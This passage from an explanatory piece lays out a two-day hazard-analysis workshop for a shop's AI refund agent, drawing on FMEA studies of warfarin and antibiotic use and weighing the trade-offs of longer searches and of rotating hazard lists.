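1. **Draw the system and state its purpose (1 hour).** The drawing should include the payment company and customers who might struggle to use the agent, because both warfarin groups missed hazards that their diagram left out. The purpose should be to pay every customer whose goods arrive damaged, so that a customer who can't take a photograph counts as a failure. Anything that seems out of scope goes on a separate sheet.
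2. **List hazards alone (45 minutes).** Nobody sees a list or talks, so that neither examples nor colleagues can narrow the search.
3. **Split into pairs with different lists (3 hours).** One pair uses guidewords and the other uses a harm taxonomy reworded for the shop. Each pair has one engineer, so that the division between technical and other staff doesn't match the division between lists.
4. **Fill out the catch-all (45 minutes).** Each pair names five hazards that fit none of its entries, since an empty "other" heading gives people little to work with.

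On the second day, it would:

5. **Hold a premortem (1 hour).** Everyone imagines that the shop has withdrawn the agent after six months and writes down reasons alone. At least half must involve the shop's own decisions, to counter the tendency to blame outsiders.
6. **Check incident records (1 hour).** This comes late so that reported cases don't dominate the earlier steps, but the team shouldn't skip it. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, groups who analysed the use of two antibiotics left out missed doses, the failure staff had reported most often.
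7. **Merge the lists (1½ hours).** The team first writes down a matching rule, such as "two entries match if the same fix would prevent both", because the rule can change the overlap estimate severalfold. It then compares the pairs' lists from the first day. A small overlap is a reason to schedule another session, but a large one doesn't prove that the search is complete.
8. **Rate the hazards and assign the work (2 hours).** The team rates the merged list once, privately at first to limit anchoring. Separate ratings would be hard to combine, since the Ministry of Defence's two contractors agreed on the severity of only 23 of their 35 shared hazards.
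9. **Record where each hazard came from (30 minutes).** The shop can then see which steps and lists produced useful findings, and choose a different list for the next review.

If the team has only one day, it could drop the overlap count and shorten the work in pairs. Listing hazards individually and checking incident records take less than two hours in total, so the team should keep both steps.

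### More to sort and less to compare

A longer search produces more findings, many of them duplicates or minor. At the warfarin clinic, someone would have had to sort more than 100 risks instead of 61 or 72. If the sorting delays the repair of a serious fault, the extra search could do more harm than good. A demanding procedure may also discourage people from doing any analysis. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, hospital staff proposed 19 topics over six months but completed only eight analyses and abandoned seven others for lack of time. A company that can't spare two days for every product should probably save the full plan for new or high-stakes ones.

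Changing the list, like changing the testers, makes reviews harder to compare. After the private listing at each review, the shop could ask the same few questions and compare only those answers from year to year. It could then change the rest of the list.

A new list may also be nearly the same as the old one. Many AI risk taxonomies draw on the same earlier work, so a team that switches between two of them may notice much the same hazards. Before switching, the shop could take 20 known hazards and ask two colleagues which ones each list would have brought to mind. If both lists point to the same 12, rotating them will probably add little. Guidewords and a harm taxonomy are more likely to differ, since the double refund is easy to find with guidewords and the blind customer with a harm taxonomy.
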